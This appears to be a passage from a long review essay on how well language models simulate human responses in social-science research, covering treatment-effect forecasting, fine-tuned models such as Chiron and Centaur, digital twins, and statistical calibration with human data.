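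But the ranking is often enough for choosing between messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks, and tested applications such as pilot studies and the selection of interventions. They also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model might refuse to write such posts but still help someone find the most harmful ones among existing posts.

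Human forecasters also overestimated the effects, according to taz, so averaging their forecasts with the model's doesn't remove the bias. Forecasts by both people and models may tend to assume that participants read the message carefully and without distraction.

Part of the inflation can also come from how psychologists express effects. They often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the answers to get a measure called Cohen's d. If a message moves people by 2 points and their answers have a standard deviation of 20, d is 0.1. If a simulation predicts the same 2 points but its answers have a standard deviation of 5, d is 0.4. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why models whose answers are too alike exaggerate effects. This doesn't explain why a model would predict a change of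 4 points when the true change is 2.

Simulated answers that vary too little also lead a simulation to find effects where there are none. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, again with sizes that were too large. But journals mostly publish studies that found an effect, so a model that produces an effect in nearly every experiment will score well on a test drawn from journals. Ye and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that simulations often show an effect when the human study found none.

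### Training a model on past experiments

GPT-4 had no special training for this task. Researchers have since fine-tuned models on the results of earlier experiments and report large gains.

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes models fine-tuned on individual participants' answers. The dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. Kolluri and colleagues report that in studies absent from the fine-tuning data, the predictions of their best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, were 36% more aligned with the distribution of human answers. This is a relative improvement in matching distributions. A model could get closer to people's answers in every condition and still be wrong about the difference between conditions, which is usually only a few points.

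Individual answers are often private, and most published papers give only averages and standard deviations. Ye and colleagues, who released a model called Chiron in November 2026, therefore invented participants to match the published figures. For example, a paper might report that 100 people who read a message gave an average answer of 5.2 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The team started with answers written by several language models and edited as few as possible until the 100 invented participants had the same average and standard deviation. They then trained the model on all 100 answers to the same prompt. The model can assign high probability to such varied answers only by spreading its predictions in the same way.

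Ye and colleagues trained Chiron on 63 experiments and tested it on 15 others. These are the figures they report, set beside those of the openly available Qwen model that they started from and of three leading commercial and open models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash):

| Measure | Chiron | Original Qwen model | Three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in Cohen's d (25 effects) | 0.22 | 0.80 | 1.25 to 3.90 |

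Chiron also correctly predicted the direction of 90.5% of 42 effects, compared with 78.6% to 83.3% for the other four models. Its predicted effect sizes correlated at 0.87 with the real ones, compared with 0.54 to 0.70 for the others.

The leading models' very large errors come largely from how little their answers vary. In one pair of conditions, all three gave the same answer every time. Effect sizes are calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, so a standard deviation close to zero makes them extremely large. A model whose answers vary modestly more can therefore appear to forecast much better. Chiron's average error, 0.22, is still about the size of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect.

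Chiron did worse than the others on a measure of whether the human result was statistically significant. Ye and colleagues argue that this measure rewards models that call nearly everything significant, and their counts support this. Chiron correctly identified 14 null results, compared with 2 to 5 for the other models, but it missed more of the real effects. Overall, Chiron was right about 34 of the 53 comparisons, and the best of the other models was right about 36.

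The developers ran all of these tests on their own model, and the 25 effect sizes come from only eight studies. Published studies held out of the fine-tuning may also have been in Qwen's original training data. A test on experiments that nobody has run yet would be more convincing.

Gao, Han and Liang (2026) measure what a model knows before fine-tuning by the amount of human data that a model trained only on the task at hand would need to predict equally well. We can do a similar calculation for a single treatment effect. If responses have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment with about 310 people per group estimates the effect with a standard error of 2 points. If a model's corrected forecasts typically miss by 2 points, each is about as informative as that experiment. If they typically miss by 5 points, each is only as informative as an experiment with about 50 people per group.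 A forecast can therefore be valuable before anyone has collected data but add very little to a study with thousands of participants.

### Following people as they change their minds

An average effect of 2 points could mean that everybody moved by 2 points, that one person in ten moved by 20, or that many people moved in opposite directions. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) looked at these individual movements directly in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*.

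In one study, 391 people in Britain gave their views on a universal basic income, weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, and penalty shootouts in football. For each topic, participants rated a statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", read three comments from a debating forum on Reddit, and rated the statement again. Six language models then simulated each participant, predicting the second rating from the participant's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first rating, along with the same three comments.

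Five of the six models showed no clear average bias towards favourable or unfavourable ratings, but their individual predictions were less accurate than this suggests. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average bias, 0.01 of a point, yet it missed individual ratings by 0.82 of a point on average. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview had the lowest average error on individual ratings, at 0.64. Some errors also cancelled out across topics, because the models were too favourable on some and too unfavourable on others.

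The models also mispredicted how people change their minds. Real participants mostly kept their original view, but when they changed it, they often moved a long way. Simulated participants changed their views more often but by smaller amounts. They also clustered around the middle of the scale and held extreme views less often than real people.

The models' predictions depended on having each person's real first rating. When the models had to infer that rating from demographics and personality, all six got it wrong and also failed to predict the final view. Including the demographic and personality descriptions made no consistent difference to accuracy. Pohl and colleagues warn that a simulated debate over several rounds could drift further from reality each time, since every round starts from the views produced in the last.

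The models also failed to predict how convincing people would find each comment, which seems to conflict with GPT-4's success at ranking treatments in the *Nature* study. One possible reason is that Pohl's participants disagreed so much that one person's favourite comment was often another's least favourite, and the average ranks were close together. The models ranked the comments much more consistently than people did. Language models may predict that a good argument will persuade everybody. If so, their predicted effects would add up across people while the real ones partly cancel, which would inflate the predicted average even if the models estimated fairly well how far each person can move. Pohl and colleagues didn't test this, and their own models erred towards neutral answers rather than exaggerated ones.

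### What it takes to forecast an average

The *Nature* result is hard to explain unless GPT-4 has some general knowledge of persuasion. The model predicted hundreds of effects, many from studies it can't have read about, and it matched the pooled forecasts of people who presumably relied on their own understanding of others. If those people's forecasts are a sign of social understanding, then the model's are too, unless there is a reason to treat them differently.

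One reason might be that fairly crude rules can predict many of the results. The rule that people shift their views toward the message predicts the direction of many effects, and the rule that they shift less on topics they already care about predicts some of the sizes. A forecaster could hold such rules without representing what any reader comes to believe. In the terms of the umbrella example, this is knowledge of groups, but it is more useful than knowing what groups usually say because it covers how they change.

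A better test would vary what the reader knows, as the umbrella stories did with Maria. Suppose a drug company paid for a message praising its new drug. The message's effect should shrink if readers learn about the payment and stay the same if they don't. Forecasting a single average effect doesn't require a model to make that distinction.

Interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, provide some indirect evidence on this point. For example, a message might persuade parents but not other people. Cui and colleagues found that their models reproduced only 46% to 63% of interactions, well below the rate for main effects. The models may be better at predicting what works than at predicting when or on whom it works. However, interactions also tend to be harder to replicate with real people, so the lower rate may not reflect a weakness in the models.

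### When a simulation can support a finding

A researcher can't tell from a model's accurate forecasts whether to believe its next one. Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to get a valid estimate of a treatment effect from simulated answers. In the first, which they call heuristic, researchers try to make the simulated answers interchangeable with people's by improving the prompts and fine-tuning the model. They check the model against known results and then trust it on a new question. In the second, statistical calibration, researchers also collect some human answers to the new question and use them to correct the simulated ones.

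The heuristic approach assumes that the model's errors on the new question will resemble its errors on the old ones, which nobody can check without running the experiment. The *Nature* study makes this assumption more plausible for American survey experiments on familiar topics, but offers less support for it on a new political controversy or in another country. Hullman and colleagues accept the approach for exploratory work, such as deciding which of twenty messages to test, but don't think it gives the guarantees that researchers need to confirm a finding. The sociologist Josef Brüderl also warns in *taz* that if scientists publish simulated results, later models will train on them and produce more simulated results, and the process could degenerate.

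Calibration works even if the model is badly biased. Suppose the model predicts an effect of 4 points across many profiles. The researchers also run a small experiment, in which the real effect is 2 points and the model predicts 4.1 for the same participants. They subtract the predicted effect in the experiment from the real one and add the result to the model's overall prediction, which gives 4 + (2 − 4.1) = 1.9. If the model had predicted effects ten times too large, the correction would have been bigger. The method assumes that the people in the small experiment are a random sample of the population the researchers care about.

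Calibration can make estimates more precise. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) describe simulated answers as unreliable substitutes for people and study how to use them alongside human data instead. They work out when several such methods improve precision, and offer software that helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and predictions. The best of these methods need no assumptions beyond those of an ordinary randomised experiment and, in large samples, never do worse than using the human data alone.

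The size of the gain depends on how well the model predicts differences between people in the same condition. If its predictions correlate at r with those people's answers, and researchers can generate as many simulated answers as they need, a well-tuned method reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction of up to r². With a correlation of 0.3, the reduction is at most 9%, which makes 1,000 participants about as informative as 1,100. With a correlation of 0.6, it is at most 36%, which makes them about as informative as 1,560. A model that predicts the same answer for everyone in a condition gives no gain, even if that answer is the correct average.

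## Predicting what a particular person will answer

To predict that Maria supports the gun permit law and Dan opposes it, a model needs information that distinguishes them, which it doesn't need to forecast an average effect. Several research teams have given models long interviews or people's answers to hundreds of survey questions, and their results appear to conflict. Park and colleagues closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that digital twins, which are models given such information about a particular person, were hardly more accurate than a model given no information about the person.

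### What a two-hour interview adds

In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults each spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer. It followed an existing sociological script, which began by asking for the person's life story, and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

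To simulate a participant, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the transcript, the survey answers or both, without the answers it had to predict. For comparison, they also trained some systems on other participants' answers to those same questions. Here are the results for the General Social Survey:

| What the system had | Trained on others' answers to the question? | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
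|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer only | | 59.3% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | No | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | No | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | No | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | No | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | No | 72.8% | 67% |
| Demographics (fine-tuned Qwen model) | Yes | 62.2% | 14% |
| Demographics and survey answers (decision trees) | Yes | 72.6% | 66% |
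| Interview and survey answers (fine-tuned Qwen model) | Yes | 75.2% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | | 79.5% | 100% |

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5, without subtracting a baseline, would give the combined version a more flattering 92%.

A system that predicts the same answer for everybody can't do better than always predicting the most common answer. The 13.5 points between 59.3% and 72.8% must therefore come from telling people apart, which was the first of the four tests. Demographics contribute about one of those points, and the paragraph people wrote about themselves contributes even less.

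Some of the gain comes from little more than reading the answer in the interview. Even with the overlapping questions removed, the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant might say she is in school but not whether she has a supervisor at work. The model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job, and therefore no supervisor. This is a modest kind of social modelling, because it predicts a person's answer from her circumstances without considering her beliefs or wishes.

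Most of each interview added little to accuracy. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcript with bullet points that kept the facts but not the person's way of talking, accuracy was 68.7%. The interviews were more useful than the surveys for predicting answers about work, religion and well-being, while the surveys were more useful for predicting attitudes, which may be why using both worked better than using either alone.

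Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour. A fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth co-founded a similar company. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. Their preregistration didn't cover the survey-based, combined or fine-tuned versions.

### What the decision trees show

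A decision tree sorts people into groups by a series of simple questions (does she go to church every week? does she own a gun?) and predicts the usual answer for each group. Park and colleagues used a method that adds up the predictions of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The trees learned which answers tend to go together from about 840 participants at a time, then predicted the answers of the rest.

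The program scored 72.6%, almost exactly the same as Claude with interviews and surveys combined, though nobody would say it has a theory of mind. Accuracy at this level therefore doesn't require a representation of what people believe, and Claude's score isn't evidence that it has one. With the survey answers but not the interview, Claude had information similar to what the trees had, and it scored 69.3%, about three points below them.

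But equal scores don't show that Claude works as the trees do. The trees had hundreds of other participants' answers to the question they were predicting, while Claude had none. The trees can't predict answers to a new survey question until a good number of people have answered it, whereas Claude can do so immediately. Claude's knowledge of which attitudes go together must come from its general training, which may well have included text about this survey, since the survey has run for decades and publishes its results. We can't tell from accuracy on these questions whether Claude learned much the same correlations that the trees use or also learned something about why a person with one view tends to hold another.

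The results suggest that models predict a person's answers best when they are fine-tuned on other people's answers and also given detailed information about that person. Given interviews and surveys, the open Qwen model scored 69.0% without fine-tuning and 75.2% with it. When fine-tuned with demographics alone, it scored only 62.2%. Training on hundreds of other people's answers is of limited use if the model has too little information about a person to identify which of them he or she resembles.

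### Personality and money

The combined version's predictions of five personality traits correlated with people's own scores at 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the retest. The demographic version's predictions correlated at 0.73, but their average error, 0.65 points on a five-point scale, was no smaller than the error from predicting the sample average for everybody.

The correlation is high because most people have a similar profile of traits. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans, whose scores averaged 4.0 for agreeableness and 2.7 for neuroticism. A model that predicts this average profile for everyone will usually be right that a person is more agreeable than neurotic. Prediction errors better show what Park's richer data added. Interviews closed 23% of the gap between the error from predicting the sample average and the retest error of 0.30, surveys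 closed 46%, and the two combined closed 51%.

In the money games, the extra information didn't help. Park and colleagues put all the choices on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the sample average missed by 0.28 on average, and people's own repeated choices differed by 0.21. The demographic version missed by 0.27 and the combined version by 0.29. Fine-tuning reduced the miss to 0.24, but the fine-tuned models gave nearly everyone the same answer. A single answer can beat the sample average because the median is the single guess with the smallest average miss. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people profess without showing how they act when generosity costs them money.

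### Nineteen new studies

Toubia and colleagues collected their data so that anybody could build and test digital twins. Over four rounds in early 2025, participants spent almost two and a half hours answering questions about personality, reasoning ability, money and other topics. They also took part in classic experiments on biased judgment and said which of 40 products they would buy at a given price. The first twins built from these data predicted held-out answers to the experiments and pricing questions with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for participants' own retest answers. However, Toubia and colleagues didn't check whether demographics alone would have predicted the answers as well.

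Peng and colleagues, a larger group that included several of the same researchers, tested this by inviting the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular news article or apply for a particular job. 1,784 people took part. Each participant's twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt.

Accuracy in this study gives credit for near misses. If Maria answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. Park's figure of 72.8% counts only exact matches, so it can't be compared directly with these:

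| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, GPT-4.1's own answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions, including the demographics | 0.748 | 0.20 |

(The correlation in the second row isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the differences.)

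An accuracy of 0.748 means that the twins' predictions were typically off by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Adding hundreds of a person's answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over using demographics alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The extra answers helped more with ranking people. For one outcome, how much people felt a lack of control, the full data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins ranked people much better on this outcome, but their predictions were only slightly closer to people's actual ratings.

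Changing the model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, but the highest correlation they found was 0.23, for GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned down.

These answers were also hard to predict by other means. Peng and colleagues trained decision trees separately for each outcome, using the same personal data plus other participants' answers to the question. Even when trained on 650 people, the trees had an average correlation below 0.29, so the twins' results were weak partly because a personality questionnaire is of little use for predicting these outcomes. The trees needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. The twins had no answers to the new question to learn from, so they were using some real knowledge.

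### Two correlations with the same name

Peng and colleagues point out that their 0.20 is a correlation across people, while the much higher figures in an earlier version of Park's study are correlations across questions. The two kinds of correlation differed widely in the money games, and one can be high even when the other is zero.

Suppose Maria, Dan and their colleague Ruth each rate how much they trust Congress, banks and their own doctor, from 0 to 10. The model's predictions are in brackets:

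| | Congress | Banks | Own doctor | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1 (2) | 4 (5) | 8 (9) | 1 |
| Dan | 2 (1) | 5 (4) | 9 (8) | 1 |
| Ruth | 3 (2) | 6 (5) | 10 (9) | 1 |
| Correlation across people | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

For each person, the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real answers. All are within one point, so the model would score 0.9 on Peng's measure of accuracy. But it predicts identical answers for Maria, the least trusting of the three, and Ruth, the most trusting. It has captured only that people trust their doctors more than banks, and banks more than Congress.

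Which correlation matters depends on the purpose. This model could help a hospital learn whether its patients trust doctors more than insurers, but it could not help the hospital find the patients who distrust doctors. Most questions about individual differences are of the second kind.

### Why attitudes are easier than new tasks

The different correlations explain part of the contrast between the two studies, but they can't explain Park's General Social Survey result, because a model can't do better than always guessing the most common answer unless it can tell people apart. The difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-4.1 probably isn't the main reason for the contrast, since the much smaller Qwen model reached 69.0% on Park's questions without fine-tuning.

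The outcome being predicted seems to matter more. Park's survey-based version predicted some attitudes from others in the same survey, so it could use a person's views on one moral question to predict her views on another. Peng's twins had to use personality scales and old experiments to predict behaviour in tasks that those measures were never meant to predict. Even within Park's study, where the people, transcripts and model were the same for the survey and the money games, the transcripts helped a lot with the survey but not at all with the games. *Synthetic Personalities* mentions a similar null result for using personal descriptions to predict behaviour in laboratory tasks.

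*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. Each twin had up to 766 of the person's answers and had to predict 183 others. The best correlation across people, calculated separately for each question as in Peng's study, was 0.59, three times the mega-study's figure. It came from an open model that runs on a single graphics processor. With demographics alone, the correlations were between 0.25 and 0.36.

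Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German data contain more information that distinguishes people. But they also drew the 183 test questions at random from the same pool as most of the inputs. Although they removed near-duplicates, many test questions would still have been closely related to the inputs, because the panel asks repeatedly about work, housing, income and migration. A person's answers on such subjects predict each other much better than her extraversion predicts which news articles she shares. The high correlation may therefore reflect how close the inputs were to the questions more than how well the model understood the people.

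Their best accuracy was 78.8%, again with credit for near misses on ordered and numerical answers. One of their models scored 65% to 66% with no personal information. The extra answers helped that model most on questions where the usual response was a poor guide. Going from demographics to the full data raised its accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions, but by only 2.2 points on the easiest third. Accuracy on the easiest third was already 88%, which left little for personal information to add, as with the invented question about standing trial.

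Accuracy also depended on the form of the information. Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins were more accurate with the full list of questions and answers than with a written summary. One woman had said that "reacts annoyed when others take her attention away" did not apply to her at all, the lowest of six options. The summary included only that she doesn't react annoyed, leaving out the strength of her answer. Summarising Park's interviews did little harm, perhaps because people don't give ratings when they tell their life story.

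### How simulated people differ from real ones

Equally accurate simulations can make different kinds of errors. Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in their twins. The first is that the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave when it had no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the answers of the people they represented (0.252).

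The second distortion is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were even closer to those of twins given only demographics, at a distance of 0.132. Peng and colleagues conclude that the full twins relied heavily on demographics and made little use of most of their other information.

These distances probably exaggerate the problem. Human answers contain noise that no twin can predict, while a model's answers to different prompts share that model's tendencies. Even if a twin captured every stable fact about Maria, its answers might therefore be closer to the ones the same model gives for a generic 50-year-old nurse than to Maria's own answers on the day she filled in the form.

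Park and colleagues ran similar tests on their survey data. Their demographic version agreed with a simulation of nobody in particular on 75% of answers, but with the actual person on only 61%. The combined version agreed with the simulation of nobody in particular on 64% and with the actual person on 73%. It also agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with a demographic stereotype. So a simulation can do more than reproduce a demographic stereotype, at least when it is predicting attitudes from a lot of related material.

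A third distortion is that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The training data may be partly responsible, but some groups may also be harder to predict because they answer less consistently. In Park's study, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups when predictions used demographics, and by 5.2 points when they used interviews and surveys. The groups' agreement with their own earlier answers on a retest also differed by 5.2 points.

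The fourth is a slant in the twins' opinions. Peng's twins were more likely than people to say that others can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. In a starker political example from Toubia and colleagues, about 45% of people supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them. But Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean to the left or right, so the slant may depend on the model and the questions.

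The last is hyper-rationality, which means predicting that people choose more consistently or more selfishly, by the standards of economic theory, than they do. Peng and colleagues also use the term for twins that show more knowledge than the people they model, and suspect that both problems come from the underlying model. In one of Toubia's experiments, people estimated the number of African countries in the United Nations after seeing a high or low number, and their estimates shifted towards it. Almost 99% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. In another experiment, participants could take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of the twins.

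People tend to stick with a default option. In the mega-study, the twins did not show this tendency in a new experiment, but showed it strongly in a famous published one. This looks like contamination from the training data, so tests that use only classic experiments can make twins seem more human than they are.

Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, most of which concern the sample as a whole:

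| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in each question's average, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to real people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Distance between the distributions of answers, in steps on the scale | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of all variation along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
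| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to real ones | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Hyper-rationality in the money games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The fourth, fifth and sixth rows show that simulated people's opinions are too consistent with one another. A real conservative may own three guns and still want a permit law, but a simulated one is more likely to hold the conservative view on every issue. A researcher who used the demographic version to study political polarization would greatly overestimate it.

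Interviews and surveys together removed about half of each distortion except hyper-rationality, which they didn't reduce at all. The fine-tuned Qwen model closed more of the gaps, a median of 69%, but in the games it erred in the opposite direction, contributing too much.

It doesn't seem inevitable that simulated answers vary less than real people's. One of Kinzinger and Hartmann's three models produced answers with almost exactly the human spread on average. But a simulation can have the right number of people at each extreme and still be wrong about which people belong there.

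### Whether twins can replace some of the participants

If a twin contains real information about its person, researchers should need fewer human answers to learn as much. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 comparisons from the Twin-2K-500 experiments and the original twins' predictions. Those twins ran on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

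One of these was the framing problem, in which people choose between a safe option and a risky one. Half read about the outcomes as gains and half as losses, and the loss version makes people more willing to take the risk. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among the twins, so the twins reproduced it fairly well. Wang and colleagues then compared only people who had read the same version, and found a correlation of 0.003 between the twins' answers and the real ones. The twins' answers reflected the general effect of the wording, but contained almost no information about which people were more cautious than others.

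The median correlation of this kind across the 12 comparisons was 0.028. As in the calculation for corrected treatment effects, the square of the correlation is the largest share of participants the twins could replace, which here is less than one in a thousand. The highest correlation was 0.26, enough to replace at most 7% of participants, and it came from an experiment in which the twins got the direction of the effect wrong. Replacing a tenth of the participants would require a correlation of at least about 0.32.

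Personality questions may have little to do with how somebody answers a framing problem, so Wang and colleagues added a test that should have favoured the models. They asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to predict answers from a study of how negatively Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where a person's party is directly relevant. Newer models and fuller descriptions improved some aspects of the predictions, but didn't reliably reduce the number of human answers researchers needed.

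The prospects are better for questions that resemble the data a model already has. If predictions for a new question on the German panel reached the best average correlation of 0.59, then by the same calculation they would reduce variance by at most about 35%, making 1,000 real answers as informative as about 1,530. Getting close to that would require hundreds of earlier answers from each of many more people who hadn't answered the new question. A company that runs a large survey panel may already have these answers, but a researcher recruiting strangers for a single experiment usually won't.

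## Predicting choices in psychology experiments: Centaur and its critics

Personality questionnaires turned out to be a poor guide to how people behave in an unfamiliar experiment, but a person's first fifty rounds of a game should be a much better guide to their fifty-first. Centaur, the fine-tuned language model that Orr and colleagues criticised for having no cognition in it, uses the record of an experiment up to some point to predict what the participant did next. Centaur's developers say it can predict behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words, while critics suspect that it mostly continues patterns in a sequence of key presses.

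### Turning experiments into text

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments they assembled to train Centaur. It includes 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They used only experiments that had public data on every choice and that they could turn into text without losing much information. They transcribed the experiments by hand, and each transcript covers one participant's whole session.

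*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) uses one of the experiments, a tree-planting task, as an example. Participants read in the instructions that they have two gardens, North and South, and must learn which type of tree grows best in each. They press I to plant a tree and J to reject it. In one trial, a tree with leafiness level 4 and branchiness level 1 appears in the North garden. The participant presses J and gets 0 points. The text also includes the 50 points that planting the tree would have earned.

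Suppose the next tree in the North garden is just as leafy. The transcript stops before the key press, and Centaur gives each key a probability. A reader would expect I, because the participant has just missed out on 50 points. If Centaur gives I a probability of 80%, its negative log-likelihood for this choice is 0.22 if the participant presses I and 1.61 if they press J. The transcript then continues with the key the participant actually pressed, so Centaur's wrong guesses don't carry over into later trials.

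Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues left those parameters unchanged and trained about 100 million added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training penalised only errors in predicting participants' choices, not errors in predicting the instructions, the trees or the points. The model could still use all of these to predict the choices.

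### How well it predicted new participants

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with plain Llama and 14 specialised models, mostly small formulas that psychologists devised for particular kinds of task. A typical formula for choosing between slot machines updates an estimate of what each machine pays after every result.

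Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for the specialised models. The preprint, Binz, Akata and colleagues' *Centaur* (2024), gives the same three scores. They correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the choice the participant actually made, not to rates of correct guesses. With two keys to choose from, a model that gave the participant's key a probability of 64% every time would always guess correctly.

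The advantage is small for a single choice but grows over many. An average difference of 0.13 per choice means that, over 100 choices, Centaur gave the real sequence a probability about 440,000 times higher than the specialised model did. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had a specialised model. None of the versions of Llama they tried that other developers had fine-tuned for reasoning or following instructions beat plain Llama, so the gain must come from the human choices rather than from fine-tuning as such. They also tested for memorised text and found no sign that Llama had seen the transcripts before.

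However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialised models. Binz and colleagues gave each formula a single set of parameters for all participants. If one participant switches slot machines after every loss and another never switches, the formula assumes the same learning rate for both, while Centaur can adjust its predictions to the choices in each participant's transcript. Psychologists often fit such formulas to each participant separately, as Binz and colleagues did elsewhere in the same paper. Their main result shows that Centaur predicts people better than a formula fitted to the average person, which is easier than beating one fitted to each individual.

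Centaur can also play the games, with its own choices fed back into the transcript. In a game with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and had a similar tendency to try the less familiar machine to learn about it. Its simulated players also differed from each other in some of the ways real players do.

### New stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. The probabilities in brackets are again the typical ones for the choice that people made:

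| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar game, new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

The second row covers the two-step task, a standard experiment on how people learn. A player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then asks an alien there for treasure. If a ship makes one of its rare trips to the other planet and the player finds treasure, a player who repeats what worked will take the same ship again, while one who thinks about where the ships usually go will take the other. Psych-101 contains the spaceship version, but the test used a version with magic carpets. Centaur kept its advantage with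 the new story, so that advantage can't have depended on words like "spaceship".

The test with three slot machines is less impressive than it looks, because Centaur's training data, Psych-101, includes games with two machines and games with more than three. The specialised model also did only slightly better than the 33% expected from random guessing, because Binz and colleagues had to take its settings from a game with two machines. Centaur's lead over Llama is therefore more informative than its lead over the specialised model.

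To test Centaur on logical reasoning, Binz and colleagues used questions based on the American law school admission test and kept all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data. Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama did, but still gave them a typical probability of only 19%. They then tested Centaur on six more experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games. It scored better than Llama on all six, although the difference on one, a long series of linked decisions, could easily be chance.

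### Predicting what other players will do

Most of these tasks involve slot machines, lotteries or lists of words, and predicting people's choices in them is little evidence of social understanding. The exception is an experiment in which participants had to predict another player's choices in four well-known economic games. The other player was either a person or an artificial agent with matched statistics. Binz and colleagues put Centaur in the participant's role, and it correctly predicted the human players' choices 64% of the time and the artificial agents' choices 35% of the time. Participants in the original study had also found the human players easier to predict.

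If each prediction was between two actions, as in the usual versions of such games, random guessing would be right half the time. Scoring 35% would then mean that Centaur predicted a definite pattern of play and that the artificial agent regularly departed from it. The matching makes it unlikely that this pattern was as simple as "players usually cooperate". Centaur seems to have learned something about how people's choices depend on the game they are playing.

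But Centaur was trained to predict the participants, who were themselves predicting the players. A perfect imitator of the participants would be right about the players as often as they were, even if it represented nothing about the players. Binz and colleagues describe this and the other simulated games as tests on experiments from the training data, so Centaur had probably been trained on many transcripts of people making these predictions. The 64% may therefore reflect knowledge of what people guess about each other, which is a less direct kind of social knowledge than knowledge of what the players want.

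Binz and colleagues count Centaur's failure with the artificial agent in its favour because people failed too. That is reasonable for a model of human behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of social understanding, since somebody good at working out others' intentions might have noticed that this player was odd and adapted to it. A more direct test would give Centaur new information about a player's aims, such as that she wants her rival to lose even if it costs her money, and check whether its predictions change accordingly.

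### Taking away the instructions

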